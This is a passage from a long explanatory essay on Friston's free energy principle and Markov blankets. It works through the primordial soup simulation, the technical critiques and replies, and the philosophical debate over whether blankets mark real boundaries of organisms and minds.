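where p is the steady-state probability of each state, ∇ ln p points in the direction in which the logarithm of that probability rises fastest, and Γ measures the strength of the noise. The term with Γ drives the system uphill towards more probable states and makes up for the noise, which keeps scattering it. Q produces a circulating motion along the contours, known as *solenoidal* flow, which makes states neither more nor less probable on average. Friston compares the combined motion to walking up a winding mountain path. The result requires noise without memory, and in this simple form it also requires Γ and Q to be the same everywhere.

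Friston presents step 6 as a theorem too, but it holds only under extra conditions, and most of the technical dispute is about these conditions. Step 7 adds an interpretation and further assumptions.

### Equations for inside, boundary and outside

The partition enters the mathematics through a restriction on which variables can influence which. Let η stand for the external states, b for the blanket states and μ for the internal states. Then

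rate of change of η = f₁(η, b) + ω₁

rate of change of b = f₂(η, b, μ) + ω₂

rate of change of μ = f₃(b, μ) + ω₃

Each f is some function of the variables in its brackets, and each ω is random noise, independent of the others. Because μ is missing from the first equation and η from the third, the inside and the outside can affect each other only through the blanket.

Friston then divides the blanket into *sensory* states s and *active* states a. Sensory states respond to the outside but not to the inside, and active states respond to the inside but not to the outside:

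rate of change of η = f₁(η, s, a) + ω₁

rate of change of s = f₂(η, s, a) + ω₂

rate of change of a = f₃(s, a, μ) + ω₃

rate of change of μ = f₄(s, a, μ) + ω₄

In a cell, the sensory states might describe the membrane, and the active states the protein filaments beneath it that push it outwards. In vision, the activity of the retina would be sensory and the movements of the eye active. Here "sensory" and "active" mean only that certain influences are missing, and don't imply an animal. Swapping inside and outside (η with μ, and s with a) leaves the form of the four equations unchanged, as it does for the Gaussian table, and the thing's sensory states become the active states of its surroundings.

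These equations restrict which parts influence each other, whereas step 2 of the argument is about information. Friston defined the blanket by the missing influences in 2013, and by conditional independence in the steady state in 2019. The argument needs both, because its definition of a thing uses conditional independence and its tracking result depends on the missing influences. This is a problem because neither condition guarantees the other.

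### The primordial soup

To show that blankets form on their own, Friston simulated what he called a primordial soup. It contained 128 small subsystems, which he compared to large molecules, moving in two dimensions. Each had a position, a velocity and three "electrochemical" variables that followed the Lorenz equations, a well-known model of chaos. The electrochemical variables ran at a different speed in each subsystem, with many fast subsystems and a few slow ones.

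Subsystems interacted only when they were less than one unit apart. Each subsystem's electrochemical variables responded to the average of its neighbours' variables. Subsystems repelled each other strongly at very short range, and a weaker force attracted those in similar electrochemical states. In the equations that Friston printed in 2019, two subsystems in identical states attract each other between a quarter of a unit and one unit apart, and repel each other when they are closer. If their states differ by more than about 0.69, they repel each other at every distance within range. Friction slowed all the subsystems, and a gentle pull towards the centre kept them together.

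Friston also picked a third of the subsystems at random and prevented them from influencing others electrochemically, though these "closed" subsystems still responded to their neighbours. He started the simulation from random conditions and ran it for 2,048 seconds in steps of 1/512 of a second, adding noise with a variance of one. The soup usually settled after about 1,000 seconds. With some other settings it behaved like a gas, froze into something like a crystal, or repeatedly flew apart, but he reports that most settings gave a restless steady state.

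He then looked for a blanket in four stages:

1. He made a table A of who influenced whom, counting two subsystems as coupled if they had come within range at least once in the last 256 seconds. Closed subsystems had no outgoing influences in the table.
2. He combined the entries into a second table, B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA, in which Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. B links each subsystem to its parents, its children and its children's other parents, as Pearl's rule requires.
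3. He scored each subsystem by how densely B connected it to others that were themselves densely connected, and labelled the eight with the highest scores "internal".
4. He read off the blanket of these eight from B. Blanket members that responded to external subsystems were sensory, and the rest were active.

This left 82 external subsystems and a blanket of 38. The eight internal subsystems sat close together in a small loop, with the active ones around them and the sensory ones further out. Friston compares this arrangement to a cell whose internal skeleton supports its membrane.

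Much of this picture follows from the procedure. The table counts subsystems as coupled when they are close together, so the eight most densely coupled had to be near each other, and their blanket had to surround them. The same rule would have given any other eight a blanket too. Friston also remarks that no simulation produced a closed internal subsystem. This is to be expected, because a closed subsystem is linked in B only to its parents, while an open one is also linked to its children and to their other parents, which raises its score.

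The two layers also follow from the method. Distance is the same in both directions, so any subsystem within range of an internal one is among its children. Any other subsystem that influences that child joins the blanket as another of its parents. External subsystems therefore cannot influence the blanket subsystems within range of an internal one, so these all count as active. Sensory subsystems can influence internal ones only through this active layer.

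The table also omits the forces that a closed subsystem still exerts on its neighbours, though Friston says that one table serves for both kinds of coupling because both depend on position. None of the four stages calculates whether the inside and outside are conditionally independent. Instead, they apply a rule for diagrams without loops to a network in which nearly every influence runs both ways.

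In the first of two further tests, Friston asked whether he could predict the movements of the external subsystems from the electrochemical states of the internal ones. He summarised the internal activity over the last 512 seconds in 32 patterns and looked for the best linear match between these and the motion of each external subsystem. For comparison, he repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time. Five of the 82 external subsystems were predicted better than any in the reversed data, and the best predicted was the one furthest from the internal subsystems.

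Friston puts the probability of this happening by chance at 0.00052. But if the subsystems are treated as 82 independent trials, each with a 1 in 82 chance of success, that is the probability of six or more successes. The probability of five or more is 0.0034. Even this is only a rough guide, because the subsystems affect each other, so they aren't independent. The correlation is probably real, but it doesn't show whether the internal states predict external events or cause them, a question Friston himself raises.

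In the other test, Friston closed the active, the sensory or the internal subsystems and watched for another 512 seconds. An undisturbed cluster kept its shape. When he closed the active subsystems, they were driven out of the interior and the sensory ones moved into it. When he closed the sensory subsystems, they drifted away, and when he closed the internal ones, they scattered through and beyond their blanket. This shows that the electrochemical coupling held the cluster together. It is weaker evidence that the blanket did so, because subsystems in this model attract each other only when their electrochemical states are similar, and the coupling he removed makes those states similar.

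Friston accepts that a system can have many blankets. He conjectures that we can identify living things by the blanket with the lowest entropy, the one whose states vary least, because a cell's membrane changes slowly compared with what lies on either side. He adds that low entropy isn't enough, because a petrified stone has it too.

### Does missing influence produce a blanket?

Imagine a river that feeds two reservoirs through separate channels. Neither reservoir affects the river or the other reservoir. If r is the flow of the river and u and v are the levels of the reservoirs, all measured as departures from their long-run averages, a simple model is

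rate of change of r = −r + noise

rate of change of u = −u + r + noise

rate of change of v = −v + r + noise

The three noise terms are independent and equally strong (each adds a variance of 2 per unit of time). The equations fit Friston's partition, with u as the inside, v as the outside and r as the blanket. In the steady state, the variances and covariances are:

| | Level u | Flow r | Level v |
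|---|---|---|---|
| Level u | 3/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Flow r | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Level v | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |

The levels have a correlation of 1/3, the same as the internal and external variables in the three-variable Gaussian example. There, knowing the middle variable removed the correlation completely. Here the covariance that remains once the flow is known is

1/2 − (1/2 × 1/2) / 1 = 1/4

This leaves a correlation of 1/5, so the river is not a Markov blanket. Today's flow doesn't reveal last week's, and both reservoirs still hold last week's water, so someone who knows today's flow can still learn about one reservoir by looking at the other.

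Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, proved that a lack of influence between inside and outside does not imply conditional independence, or the reverse. They studied a simple class of systems, linear with Gaussian noise, which includes the river and its reservoirs. In these systems, the first condition puts zeros in the matrix of influences, and the second puts zeros in the inverse of the covariance matrix. The paper gives one system with only the first set of zeros and another with only the second.

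Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how often the two conditions hold together. Their test systems were also linear, with equal noise on every variable. Each variable returned to its average by itself, and the variables influenced each other only weakly, according to a matrix C. They expanded the inverse covariance in powers of C. The entry linking external states y to internal states x, which must be zero for a blanket, vanishes to first order. To second order it is proportional to

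C(y,s) C(x,s)ᵀ + C(y,a) C(x,a)ᵀ

where C(y,s) is the strength with which sensory states influence external ones, and so on. Each product describes a blanket state that influences both sides at once, as the river does. The sum disappears if influence runs in a single circle, from outside to sensory to internal to active and back to outside, or if the blanket has two layers. It can also vanish if the terms happen to cancel. With stronger couplings, the exact blanket generally fails in these arrangements as well, unless every influence is matched by an equal one in return. Aguilera and colleagues conclude that blankets appear only for particular combinations of parameters.

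The blanket holds to first order in these systems, but there is no covariance between the inside and the outside at that order for it to screen off. The two don't influence each other directly, so all of their covariance is second order. If the river's influence on each reservoir is multiplied by c, the covariance between the levels is c²/2, and the part that remains once the flow is known is c²/4. With c at 0.1, these are 0.005 and 0.0025. Many real couplings are weak, but weakening the coupling here shrinks both values without changing the fraction of the covariance that the river screens off, which is always half.

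Friston and his colleagues Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr answered Biehl's group in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020). They suggest reading the critique as an objection to early formulations of the principle, not to the principle itself, which is fair because Biehl, Pollock and Kanai leave open whether the problems can be fixed. The reply also concedes that those formulations had implicit assumptions and incomplete proofs. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a doctoral thesis whose author had worked with Friston, likewise describes the early principle as a physicist's intuition that did not yet have rigorous foundations.

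The most precise reply is by Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*. They accept that missing influence does not guarantee a blanket and work out when it does. For linear systems, the answer depends on the circulating part of the motion. Suppose the internal states do not influence the external ones. The two are then conditionally independent exactly when

Σᵢ Q(η,i) H(i,μ) = 0

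The sum runs over all the variables except the external ones. Q(η,i) measures the circulation that links the external states to variable i, and H(i,μ) is the entry of the inverse covariance that links variable i to the internal states. If no circulation links the four groups of variables, every term in the sum is zero and the blanket is guaranteed. The river fails the test because its influence is one-way, which always involves some circulation.

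The simplest remedy is to require that circulation not link the inside or the outside to anything else. Biehl and colleagues show that influence between groups then can't run in one direction only. External states don't influence active states, so active states can't influence external ones. Sensory states can't influence internal ones for the same reason. The four groups therefore form a chain from external to sensory to active to internal, which is the arrangement that Friston's procedure produced in the soup. If sensory states never affect the inside directly, it is hard to see why they should be called sensory. Aguilera and colleagues object that the requirement would exclude living things, because it makes every exchange between the groups symmetric, while living things exchange matter and energy with their surroundings asymmetrically.

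Heins and Da Costa's version is more permissive, allowing circulation between external and sensory states and between active and internal states. Sensory states can then influence internal ones while the blanket remains, provided certain terms are zero. This answers the objection about the chain. But Aguilera and colleagues had already considered this arrangement and could not see how to connect it with the minimisation of free energy, on which the tracking claim depends.

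Heins and Da Costa also argue that exact blankets may be common in large systems. If each variable interacts only with a few neighbours, most entries of Q and H are zero. As the number of variables grows, the non-zero entries become very unlikely to coincide, so the terms in the sum vanish with high probability. In non-linear systems they need a further locality condition, that the circulation linking two variables does not depend on any third. They present this as a reason to expect blankets where forces are short-range, and leave checking realistic models to later work.

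The argument is more convincing for some pairs of variables than for others. A molecule deep inside a cell and one far outside it are unlikely to share any neighbours. But two molecules on opposite sides of the same patch of thin membrane are like the two reservoirs, since both respond to that patch and may retain traces of what it did earlier. A thicker boundary would screen them off from each other better. Heins and Da Costa acknowledge that whether systems without blankets are rare also depends on which systems one expects to meet.

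### What the internal states are supposed to track

Even with a perfect blanket, the argument needs an account of how states on one side can be *about* states on the other. In the three-variable Gaussian example, the most likely values of the internal and external variables are both half the value of the blanket variable, so an observer who knew the most likely internal value could infer the most likely external value.

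Variational free energy puts this in the language of inference. Let q be the probability distribution over external states that an internal state is taken to encode. The free energy is

F = −ln p(b) + D

The first term is the *surprise* of the blanket state, which is large when that state is improbable. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the true distribution of the external states given the blanket. It is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If the blanket variable is 2 and q has the right variance and a mean of m, D equals (m − 1)². The most likely internal state encodes m = 1, which minimises F for this blanket state. One could therefore describe the internal variable as having inferred the external state.

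The match between the two sides that this description relies on does not require a Markov blanket. Aguilera and colleagues show that, in linear systems, a mapping between the most likely internal and external states exists whenever the relevant blocks of covariances can be inverted. Each reservoir's most likely level is half the river's flow, so either could be said to represent the other, although the river is not a blanket between them.

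The free energy principle needs more than a statistical boundary because it is about how the internal states move. Friston argued in 2013 that the flow of internal and active states leaves no slope in the divergence D, and concluded that q must equal the true distribution. Biehl and colleagues point out that this does not follow, because D can be flat without being zero. They also give a counterexample to the central lemma, when it is read at face value. Their objections apply to the claim that agents that minimise free energy emerge from the physics, not to models in which a researcher simply assumes such an agent.

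Aguilera and colleagues find another gap in the step from average movement to actual behaviour. Suppose the river's flow is 2 above its average. The average level of a reservoir on such occasions is 1, so the level changes at an average rate of −1 + 2 = 1, and the reservoir is filling. But the most likely level, given the flow alone, is always half the flow. The flow is falling back at an average rate of 2, so the most likely level is falling at an average rate of 1, even though the level itself is rising on average. The most likely level also fluctuates with the noise in the river, which averages out of the level's average movement.

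In weakly coupled systems, Aguilera and colleagues find that the two quantities agree to first order only if there is no noise and the blanket does not influence the outside. Such a system could sense its surroundings but never affect them. They also simulated a system with two external and two internal variables, one sensory and one active, and random couplings of plus or minus 0.1. The path predicted by the free energy gradient diverged from the actual path as errors from the noise accumulated.

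In later versions, the principle is only that a system behaves on average as if it were making inferences. This average is like the one neuroscientists take over many responses to the same stimulus. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that the organisms in a population maximise fitness on average. That might be true, but it would be little help in predicting what a particular organism does next, because that depends on the organism's own history.

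### Blankets over whole histories

The river fails as a blanket because its present flow does not record its past. Given a complete record of the flow, any remaining variation in each reservoir's level would come from that reservoir's own noise, so knowing one level would not help predict the other. This suggests defining the blanket over histories, or *paths*, rather than over states at a single moment. In the version that Heins and Da Costa take up, the history of the inside does not influence the sensory states, and the history of the outside does not influence the active states.

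With this change, the four equations of the partition do yield conditional independence. Divide time into very short steps. The equations and their independent noise terms give a probability for each group's next move:

- external: depends on η, s and a
- sensory: depends on η, s and a
- active: depends on s, a and μ
- internal: depends on s, a and μ

The probability of a whole history is the product of these probabilities over all the steps. When the history of s and a is fixed, the external and sensory factors contain η but not μ, and the active and internal factors contain μ but not η. The product therefore splits into an outside part and an inside part, which is what conditional independence means. The only other requirement is that the inside and outside start out conditionally independent given the blanket.

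The derivation also requires the blanket to be divided into sensory and active states, because the three equations for outside, blanket and inside are not enough by themselves. If a single blanket variable responded to both sides, its factor would contain both η and μ, and the product would not split. Knowing that variable's history would then make the two sides statistically dependent, just as knowing that the smoke alarm is sounding makes smoke and a press of the test button dependent.

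Defining blankets over paths removes the conditions on circulation and the need for a steady state. The counterexamples about steady states therefore no longer apply, and the ageing and death of organisms are no longer a difficulty. Direct influences remain a problem, because an X-ray that reaches a neuron without passing through the blanket violates the four equations.

The drawback is that a thing no longer has a statistical boundary at a given moment. Separating the inside of a cell from its surroundings may require the membrane's whole history since some starting point, not just its present state. The tracking claim must change as well. It was that the most likely internal state matches the most likely external state for each *present* state of the blanket, but an observer who uses the blanket's whole history will generally arrive at a different estimate of what is outside. To match that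 estimate, an internal state would have to carry a summary of the history, and the four equations do not guarantee that it does.

The path version also removes the link with persistence. In the original argument, a thing had to last long enough for its probabilities to settle before the theorem about steady states applied. The path version relies only on which variables influence which, and it applies equally to a system that falls apart within a second, as long as the equations hold until then.

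## Whether the boundary is in the system or in the model

Every version of the argument from Markov blankets begins with someone listing variables and recording which ones influence which. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that writers on the free energy principle often forget this and mistake a feature of their models for a part of the cells, brains and people they are modelling.

Bruineberg and colleagues propose separate names for two kinds of Markov blanket. A *Pearl blanket* is part of a model, and it shows a modeller which variables she can ignore when she estimates another one. A *Friston blanket* is a boundary in the world, such as a cell membrane, that is supposed to separate an organism from its surroundings. The difference is like that between contour lines on a map, which only help people read the landscape, and the rivers on it, which stand for things in the landscape. Bruineberg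 and colleagues think that Markov blankets began as a modelling device and that many researchers now treat them as real boundaries.

A 2018 paper by Micah Allen and Friston uses "Markov blanket" both as a way to describe a system's boundary and as a name for the boundary itself. On one page, the boundary "can be described as a Markov blanket", which implies only that the description is useful. On the next page, a system's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket". This second use requires a boundary that is part of the system, such as a membrane whose breaking can kill an organism, because an organism can't die just because people stop describing it in a certain way.

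The comparison with contour lines is less damaging to Friston's position than it seems. A contour line exists only on the map, but the 200-metre line marks where the ground is 200 metres high, and the ground has that height whether or not anyone maps it. The surveyor chooses the interval between the lines, but the shape of the hill determines where each one runs. Friston's defenders could therefore agree that Markov blankets belong to the map and still ask what feature of the system they record.

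Bruineberg and colleagues present those defenders with a dilemma. If Markov blankets are Pearl blankets, they are useful and harmless, but they don't establish where an organism ends. If they are Friston blankets, the defenders need a separate argument that the world is divided up the way the model is. The mathematics can't provide that argument, and the premises added to make it "may in the end be doing all of the interesting work themselves".

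The two kinds of blanket also belong to different research projects. In *inference with a model*, a scientist or a brain uses a model to estimate hidden causes. For example, one group of neuroscientists used brain recordings and eye-tracking to choose between models that people's brains might use to direct their gaze. In *inference within a model*, the researcher puts the organism and its surroundings into a single model and asks when one part comes to infer the state of the other. Friston's primordial soup belongs to this project. Bruineberg and colleagues accept it as a toy model but object when people draw conclusions from it about real organisms without further argument.

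### Choosing what counts as inside

A Markov blanket is defined relative to a set of internal variables, so a modeller must choose those variables before identifying the blanket. One of the networks Bruineberg and colleagues use describes a burglar alarm and what might set it off. A neighbour, John, has promised to phone if he hears the alarm, but he has tinnitus and sometimes phones when it is silent.

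Each of the network's eight variables has a blanket. The blanket of John's phone call consists of the alarm and his tinnitus, yet nobody would say that the call is a thing with those two as its outer surface.

Organisms raise the same difficulty. In a preprint of the paper, Bruineberg and colleagues point out that a modeller can draw a Markov blanket around half a cell as well as around a whole one. They also quote a 2019 paper by Maxwell Ramstead and others, who first write that blankets result from a system's own dynamics, so that living things "carve out their own boundaries", but later write of "placing our Markov blanket around Homo sapiens". If researchers can place a blanket wherever they like, it is hard to see how the organism creates its own boundary.

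This objection is weaker than it may seem, because once a modeller has fixed the network and the internal variables, Pearl's rule determines the blanket. Similarly, someone who asks which countries border Switzerland has chosen Switzerland but not its neighbours. The real problem is that arbitrary collections of variables also have blankets, so having one doesn't distinguish a thing from an arbitrary collection. Universalism about composition, the view that any collection of things makes up a further thing, is too permissive in the same way.

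### The doctor's hammer

A doctor taps the tendon at a patient's knee and the leg kicks. Bruineberg and colleagues describe this with a network of seven variables. The doctor's intention leads to the hammer blow, and the patient's intention leads to a motor command from the brain. Either can make neurons in the spinal cord fire. The leg moves when those neurons fire or when somebody else kicks it.

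If the motor command is internal, its blanket contains its parent, the patient's intention; its child, the spinal neurons; and the spinal neurons' other parent, the hammer. Under Friston's rules, the hammer is then a sensory state, and so part of the patient's boundary. Treating the spinal neurons as internal instead doesn't help, because their blanket also contains the hammer, along with the motor command, the leg's movement and the stranger's kick. In the preprint, this raises the question of whether the spinal neurons are now supposed to be inferring the doctor's intentions from the hammer.

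Several writers on the free energy principle describe a blanket as consisting of parents and children only, which would leave out the hammer. Without the hammer, the blanket no longer screens anything off. If the spinal neurons have fired, learning that the doctor struck the tendon makes a motor command from the patient less likely, as with the smoke alarm and its test button. So the modeller must either count the hammer as part of the patient's boundary or give up conditional independence as the test of where the boundary lies.

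She could reply that the network is too crude because it leaves out the sensory signal. The hammer stretches the muscle through the tendon, and a sensory nerve carries a signal from there to the spinal cord. If she adds a variable for this signal, it replaces the hammer in the blanket of the motor command, and the hammer becomes external. The boundary now lies inside the patient's leg, which is much more sensible.

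The repair works only because she added the new variable on the patient's side, which she did because she already took the nerve to belong to the patient and the hammer to the doctor. If she had divided the hammer into a handle and a head instead, the network would also have become more detailed, but the head would have stayed in the blanket.

### Nearer causes and other variables

Bruineberg and colleagues think that this problem is general. A modeller can nearly always insert another cause between the sensory states and the inside, even though sensory states are supposed to be the last causes before it. They quote Michael Anderson, who argued that anyone looking for the cause closest to the brain will end up with the chemicals at the nearest synapse, or the ions at the last gate. Which variables belong in a network depends on the data, the question and even the available computing power.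 For example, a researcher with brain scans that average over many neurons can't model the firing of a single one. Conditional independence therefore depends on the model, and so does any boundary based on it.

The old blanket can survive when a more detailed description inserts a nearer cause. Suppose that influence runs in a chain from the outside to the skin, then to a nerve, then to the brain. Knowing the state of either the skin or the nerve screens the brain off from the outside, so including the nerve in the description adds a boundary without removing the one at the skin.

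Other changes of description are more damaging. The two calculations below illustrate Bruineberg and colleagues' point with numbers, though they do not come from their work. Both start from the three-variable Gaussian example, in which the internal and external variables each equal half the blanket variable plus their own noise. The covariance between the internal and external variables is 1/4, and it falls to zero once the blanket variable is known.

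Imagine first that an observer reads the blanket variable with an imperfect instrument, which adds independent noise of variance 1. The variance of the reading is then 2, although its covariance with each of the other variables is still 1/2. The covariance that remains once she knows the reading is

1/4 − (1/2 × 1/2) / 2 = 1/8

The reading is therefore not a blanket. The remaining correlation is 1/5, the same as between the two reservoirs once the river's flow is known. A more accurate instrument would reduce this correlation, but any measurement error would leave some.

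A realist has good reason to blame the instrument for this, because the remaining covariance approaches zero as the observer averages more independent readings. With n readings it is 1/(4(n + 1)), so nine readings reduce it to 1/40 and ninety-nine to 1/400, as one would expect if the blanket were there all along. This answer is weaker when the error comes from coarse-graining. A biologist who records only the average voltage across a membrane leaves out the differences between patches. If those differences affect both sides, they act like noise in her blanket variable, and she has to change her variables to remove them because measuring the average again won't help.

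In the other calculation, the observer measures everything perfectly but describes the system differently. She replaces the internal and external variables with their sum and their difference (internal minus external). The table of variances and covariances becomes:

| | Sum | Blanket | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Blanket | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 1 |

She has lost no information, since half the sum plus half the difference gives back the internal variable. But the difference is now independent of everything else. The blanket variable has nothing to screen off, because the sum and the difference are independent whether or not its value is known. The system now has two unconnected parts, one containing the difference and the other containing the sum and the old boundary, rather than an inside, a boundary and an outside.

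It is possible to go further. If she also subtracts the blanket variable from the sum, she gets three variables of variance 1 that are all independent of each other. The same steps can be run in reverse. Take three quantities x, y and z that have nothing to do with each other, such as the static on three radios in different cities, each with a Gaussian distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. Then define

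blanket = x

internal = (x + y + z) / 2

external = (x + y − z) / 2

These have exactly the same variances and covariances as the original example, so arithmetic alone has produced an inside, a boundary and an outside. A blanket is therefore evidence of a boundary only if there is some other reason to think the variables describe real features of the system.

### What could favour the original variables

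One reason might be locality. If the internal variable is the temperature of one room and the external variable is the temperature of another, each describes a particular place, but their difference doesn't. Physical influences usually spread from a place to its neighbours, no matter who describes them. By this standard, the mixtures of radio static look like a trick, because each combines signals from several cities.

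Locality can't be the whole answer, because physicists also rely on quantities that are spread out. A guitar string vibrates in several patterns at once, and each pattern involves the entire string. On an ideal string, the patterns don't affect each other, so they are better variables for predicting the motion than the positions of small pieces of string. The order parameters of a convection pattern are spread out as well, and Friston himself describes large things by mixtures of the states of smaller ones. Using locality to choose the variables also takes away part of the statistical account's appeal, because the account had seemed to find boundaries without using the arrangement of things in space.

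Another reason might be *causal intervention*, which means changing one variable and watching which others respond. The Gaussian table alone cannot show which would respond, because it fits more than one causal structure. The blanket variable might influence the other two, as in the original construction, or the internal variable might influence the blanket variable, which in turn influences the external one. If an experimenter sets the internal variable to 3, the averages of the other two stay at zero in the first case. In the second, the average of the blanket variable rises to 2 and that of the external variable to 1. The statistics before the intervention are the same in both cases, but only in the second is the blanket a channel through which the inside affects the outside.

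Bruineberg and colleagues acknowledge that scientists have successfully used Bayesian networks to divide physical systems into parts. They add that these scientists used the networks to plan interventions, which requires a model of how the parts influence each other, not just one that predicts well.

Interventions also give some reason to prefer the two temperatures to their sum and difference, as the radiator did in the building with four rooms. But this reason depends on the equipment. Radiators let people control each room's temperature separately. If a building has only a heat pump that moves heat between two identical rooms, people can change the difference but hardly change the sum, so they can't control either temperature alone.

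So once the variables are fixed, there is a fact about where the boundary lies, and locality and intervention give good reasons for choosing some variables over others. Bruineberg and colleagues are right that conditional independence doesn't supply these reasons. Their dilemma is less threatening than it sounds, though, because the missing premises needn't be deep metaphysical ones. For example, anyone can use a thermometer to test whether a radiator warms one room or two.

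### Realist and pragmatic replies

Bruineberg and colleagues describe three positions that a supporter of Friston might take. Literalists hold that the world is itself a network, made of smaller networks with blankets of their own. Bruineberg and colleagues call this a "blanket-oriented ontology" and object that it has to be assumed from the start and can't be derived from the mathematics. Realists hold that blankets represent real boundaries without being identical to them. They need a principled way to match the model to the world, but the usual method, choosing the simplest model that accounts for the data, works only after somebody has chosen the data. Instrumentalists claim only that it is useful to model the world with blankets. Bruineberg and colleagues find this position the least problematic and also the least interesting.

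*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the paper with 35 commentaries. Some commentators defended realism without literalism. One realist complaint was that the distinction between Pearl and Friston blankets leaves out other ways to be a realist about a formal model. Every formal model in science needs an account of how a physical system implements it, so blankets are no worse off than the others in this respect.

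The centre of mass is a good test of this reply. A wedding ring's centre of mass is calculated and lies in the empty space in the middle, yet hardly anyone would say that physicists invented it, since it affects how the ring spins when thrown. Everyone who calculates it correctly puts it in the same place, whatever coordinates they use. Blankets lack this stability, as the sum and difference show. To argue that a blanket is real in the same way, a realist would have to say which descriptions count as equally good and then show that the blanket survives a change from one to another.

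Other commentators replied more pragmatically that Markov blankets don't tell us what exists and don't need to. Researchers can use them to find patterns in data and keep them if they help. This reply avoids the dilemma by accepting its harmless side, that blankets are only tools for analysis. But it gives up the claim that everything that persists has a blanket, since a tool for analysing cells isn't a property of the cells themselves.

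*The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) is more critical of Friston than the original paper. It argues that Friston blankets fail to fill the role that supporters of the free energy principle give them, even if we accept them as a theoretical idea. If that is right, supplying the missing premises wouldn't help.

*The Emperor Is Naked* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) organises its response to the commentaries around three questions: whether Friston blankets are just Pearl blankets, what using them commits people to, and what the blankets can explain. It ends by criticising the indiscriminate use of both Markov blankets and the free energy principle.

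### Where the mind ends

A dispute between two philosophers shows what happens when people use Markov blankets to settle a question about boundaries. Jakob Hohwy argues that a Markov blanket closes the mind off from the world. On his account, the mind begins where the sensory receptors deliver their signals and ends where the brain delivers its predictions about movement, mainly in the spinal cord. Once the states at this boundary are known, he says, nothing outside it adds information about what the mind will do. Most of the body is also outside this boundary. He concludes that a mind could not distinguish two very different worlds that gave it similar signals, so a clever enough demon could deceive it completely.

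In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, Andy Clark accepts that organisms have blankets but argues that the boundary of a living agent is neither unique nor fixed. Blankets sit inside larger blankets and change over time, and which one to emphasise depends on what a theorist wants to explain. Clark also defends the *extended mind thesis*, the view that things outside the body are sometimes part of a person's mind. The standard example is Otto, a man with a failing memory who writes addresses in a notebook and looks them up later. Clark thinks the notebook is part of Otto's mind if it does for him what memory does for other people.

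Clark uses experiments on reading to suggest that understanding emotional language normally involves a loop that runs through the face. David Havas and colleagues used Botox to stiffen people's faces and found that this slowed their reading of emotional sentences, such as "your closest friend has just been hospitalized". In a follow-up, Neal and Chartrand used a gel to strengthen the feedback from people's faces, and this sped up their reading.

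Hohwy can accept all these results. The face affects reading through nerves, and if a researcher knew exactly what signals those nerves delivered, also knowing the state of the face might not help her predict what the brain would do. She could therefore draw one blanket at the receptors, with the face outside, and another at the skin, with the face inside. The experiments do not favour either blanket, because both describe the same loop.

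Hohwy's own argument also seems to need more than one blanket. He identifies the agent with the internal states of a system that minimises free energy. Clark replies that such a system is the whole organism, including its face and hands. If internalism means only that there is a boundary around the whole organism, Clark has no reason to reject it, because it is compatible with his claim that the mind is not confined to the brain.

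A blanket also doesn't cut the mind off from the world in the way that Hohwy's demon suggests. If the external variable's own noise in the Gaussian example had a variance of 0.01 instead of 1/2, anyone who knew the blanket variable could guess the external one very closely, and the blanket would still screen off the inside perfectly. Screening means that the inside has no source of information about the outside other than the blanket, which can still be a good source. The demon is a problem for anyone who learns about the world through signals that something else could have produced, whether or not those signals form a blanket.

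Whether a candle flame has a Markov blanket can depend on the variables used to describe it. Clark quotes Friston's claim that the surface of a cell may be a Markov blanket but that a flame cannot have one, because gas streaming from its surface destroys any pattern of interactions between molecules almost at once. This is plausible if the variables describe particular molecules. But a physicist might instead record the temperature, motion and composition of the gas at fixed points around the wick. If influence passed only between neighbouring points, a thick enough layer of them would separate the flame from the room, at least if she used the layer's whole history. (In reality, light from the flame would cross the layer, so she would need to include that too.) However, the same method would put an equally good blanket around any patch of still air in the room.

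Clark's claim that blankets move raises a different problem. Friston's equations permanently assign each variable to the inside, the blanket or the outside. If a molecule from outside a cell becomes part of its membrane and later ends up inside, a variable that describes that molecule has to change groups, and the equations contain no rule for this. So Clark needs some way to tell whether a later blanket is the same boundary in a new position or the boundary of something else, although the blanket was partly meant to explain how to follow a thing through time.

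Hohwy has suggested choosing between blankets by picking the system that minimises the most free energy. Bruineberg and colleagues doubt this can work, because identifying such systems requires first dividing states into active and sensory ones, which is the division in question. The criterion also admits too many systems. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg showed that even a Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed, can be described as minimising free energy. Other researchers have given similar descriptions of the Earth's climate and of reactions involving enzymes.

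Facchin argues in *Extended predictive minds* that using blankets to decide whether the mind extends is circular. He makes this objection even while granting, for the sake of argument, Friston's view that blankets are objective boundaries of living systems, though not necessarily continuous physical ones like a fence. Otto's case shows why the objection is plausible. A researcher can draw a blanket around Otto's body, which leaves his notebook outside, or around Otto and the notebook together. To say which blanket is the boundary of Otto's mind, researchers must first agree on whether looking things up in the notebook is a kind of remembering.

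Facchin adds that the verdicts people have drawn from blankets are often implausible. They also conflict with the *parity principle*, which says that if we would count a process as mental inside the head, we shouldn't refuse to do so just because it happens elsewhere. His last objection is that blankets make internalism trivially true. Whichever blanket we choose as the boundary of the mind, the mind will be inside it, even if the blanket goes around the notebook. Facchin believes that the mind can extend beyond the body, but he doesn't think blankets support his view any more than Hohwy's.

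## Choosing among boundaries by how well they predict

If a flame, a patch of still air and half a cell can all have Markov blankets, we need another criterion to tell which blankets belong to things. One proposal is to divide the system in whichever way gives the shortest description of what it does, or the most accurate predictions of what it will do next, and to count the resulting parts as the real things.

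The better a theory predicts observations, the more briefly they can be described using it. Suppose a lamp flashes red or green four times. Under one theory, the colours must alternate, so only two sequences are possible, each with a probability of 1/2. Under another, all sixteen sequences are possible, each with a probability of 1/16. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for an event of probability p. If the colours do alternate, describing the flashes therefore takes one bit under the first theory and four under the second. Bayesian statisticians use the same probabilities to compare theories. If both theories seemed equally likely beforehand, the first is now eight times as likely as the second, which also fits the flashes but would have fitted any other sequence equally well.

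### Patterns and noise

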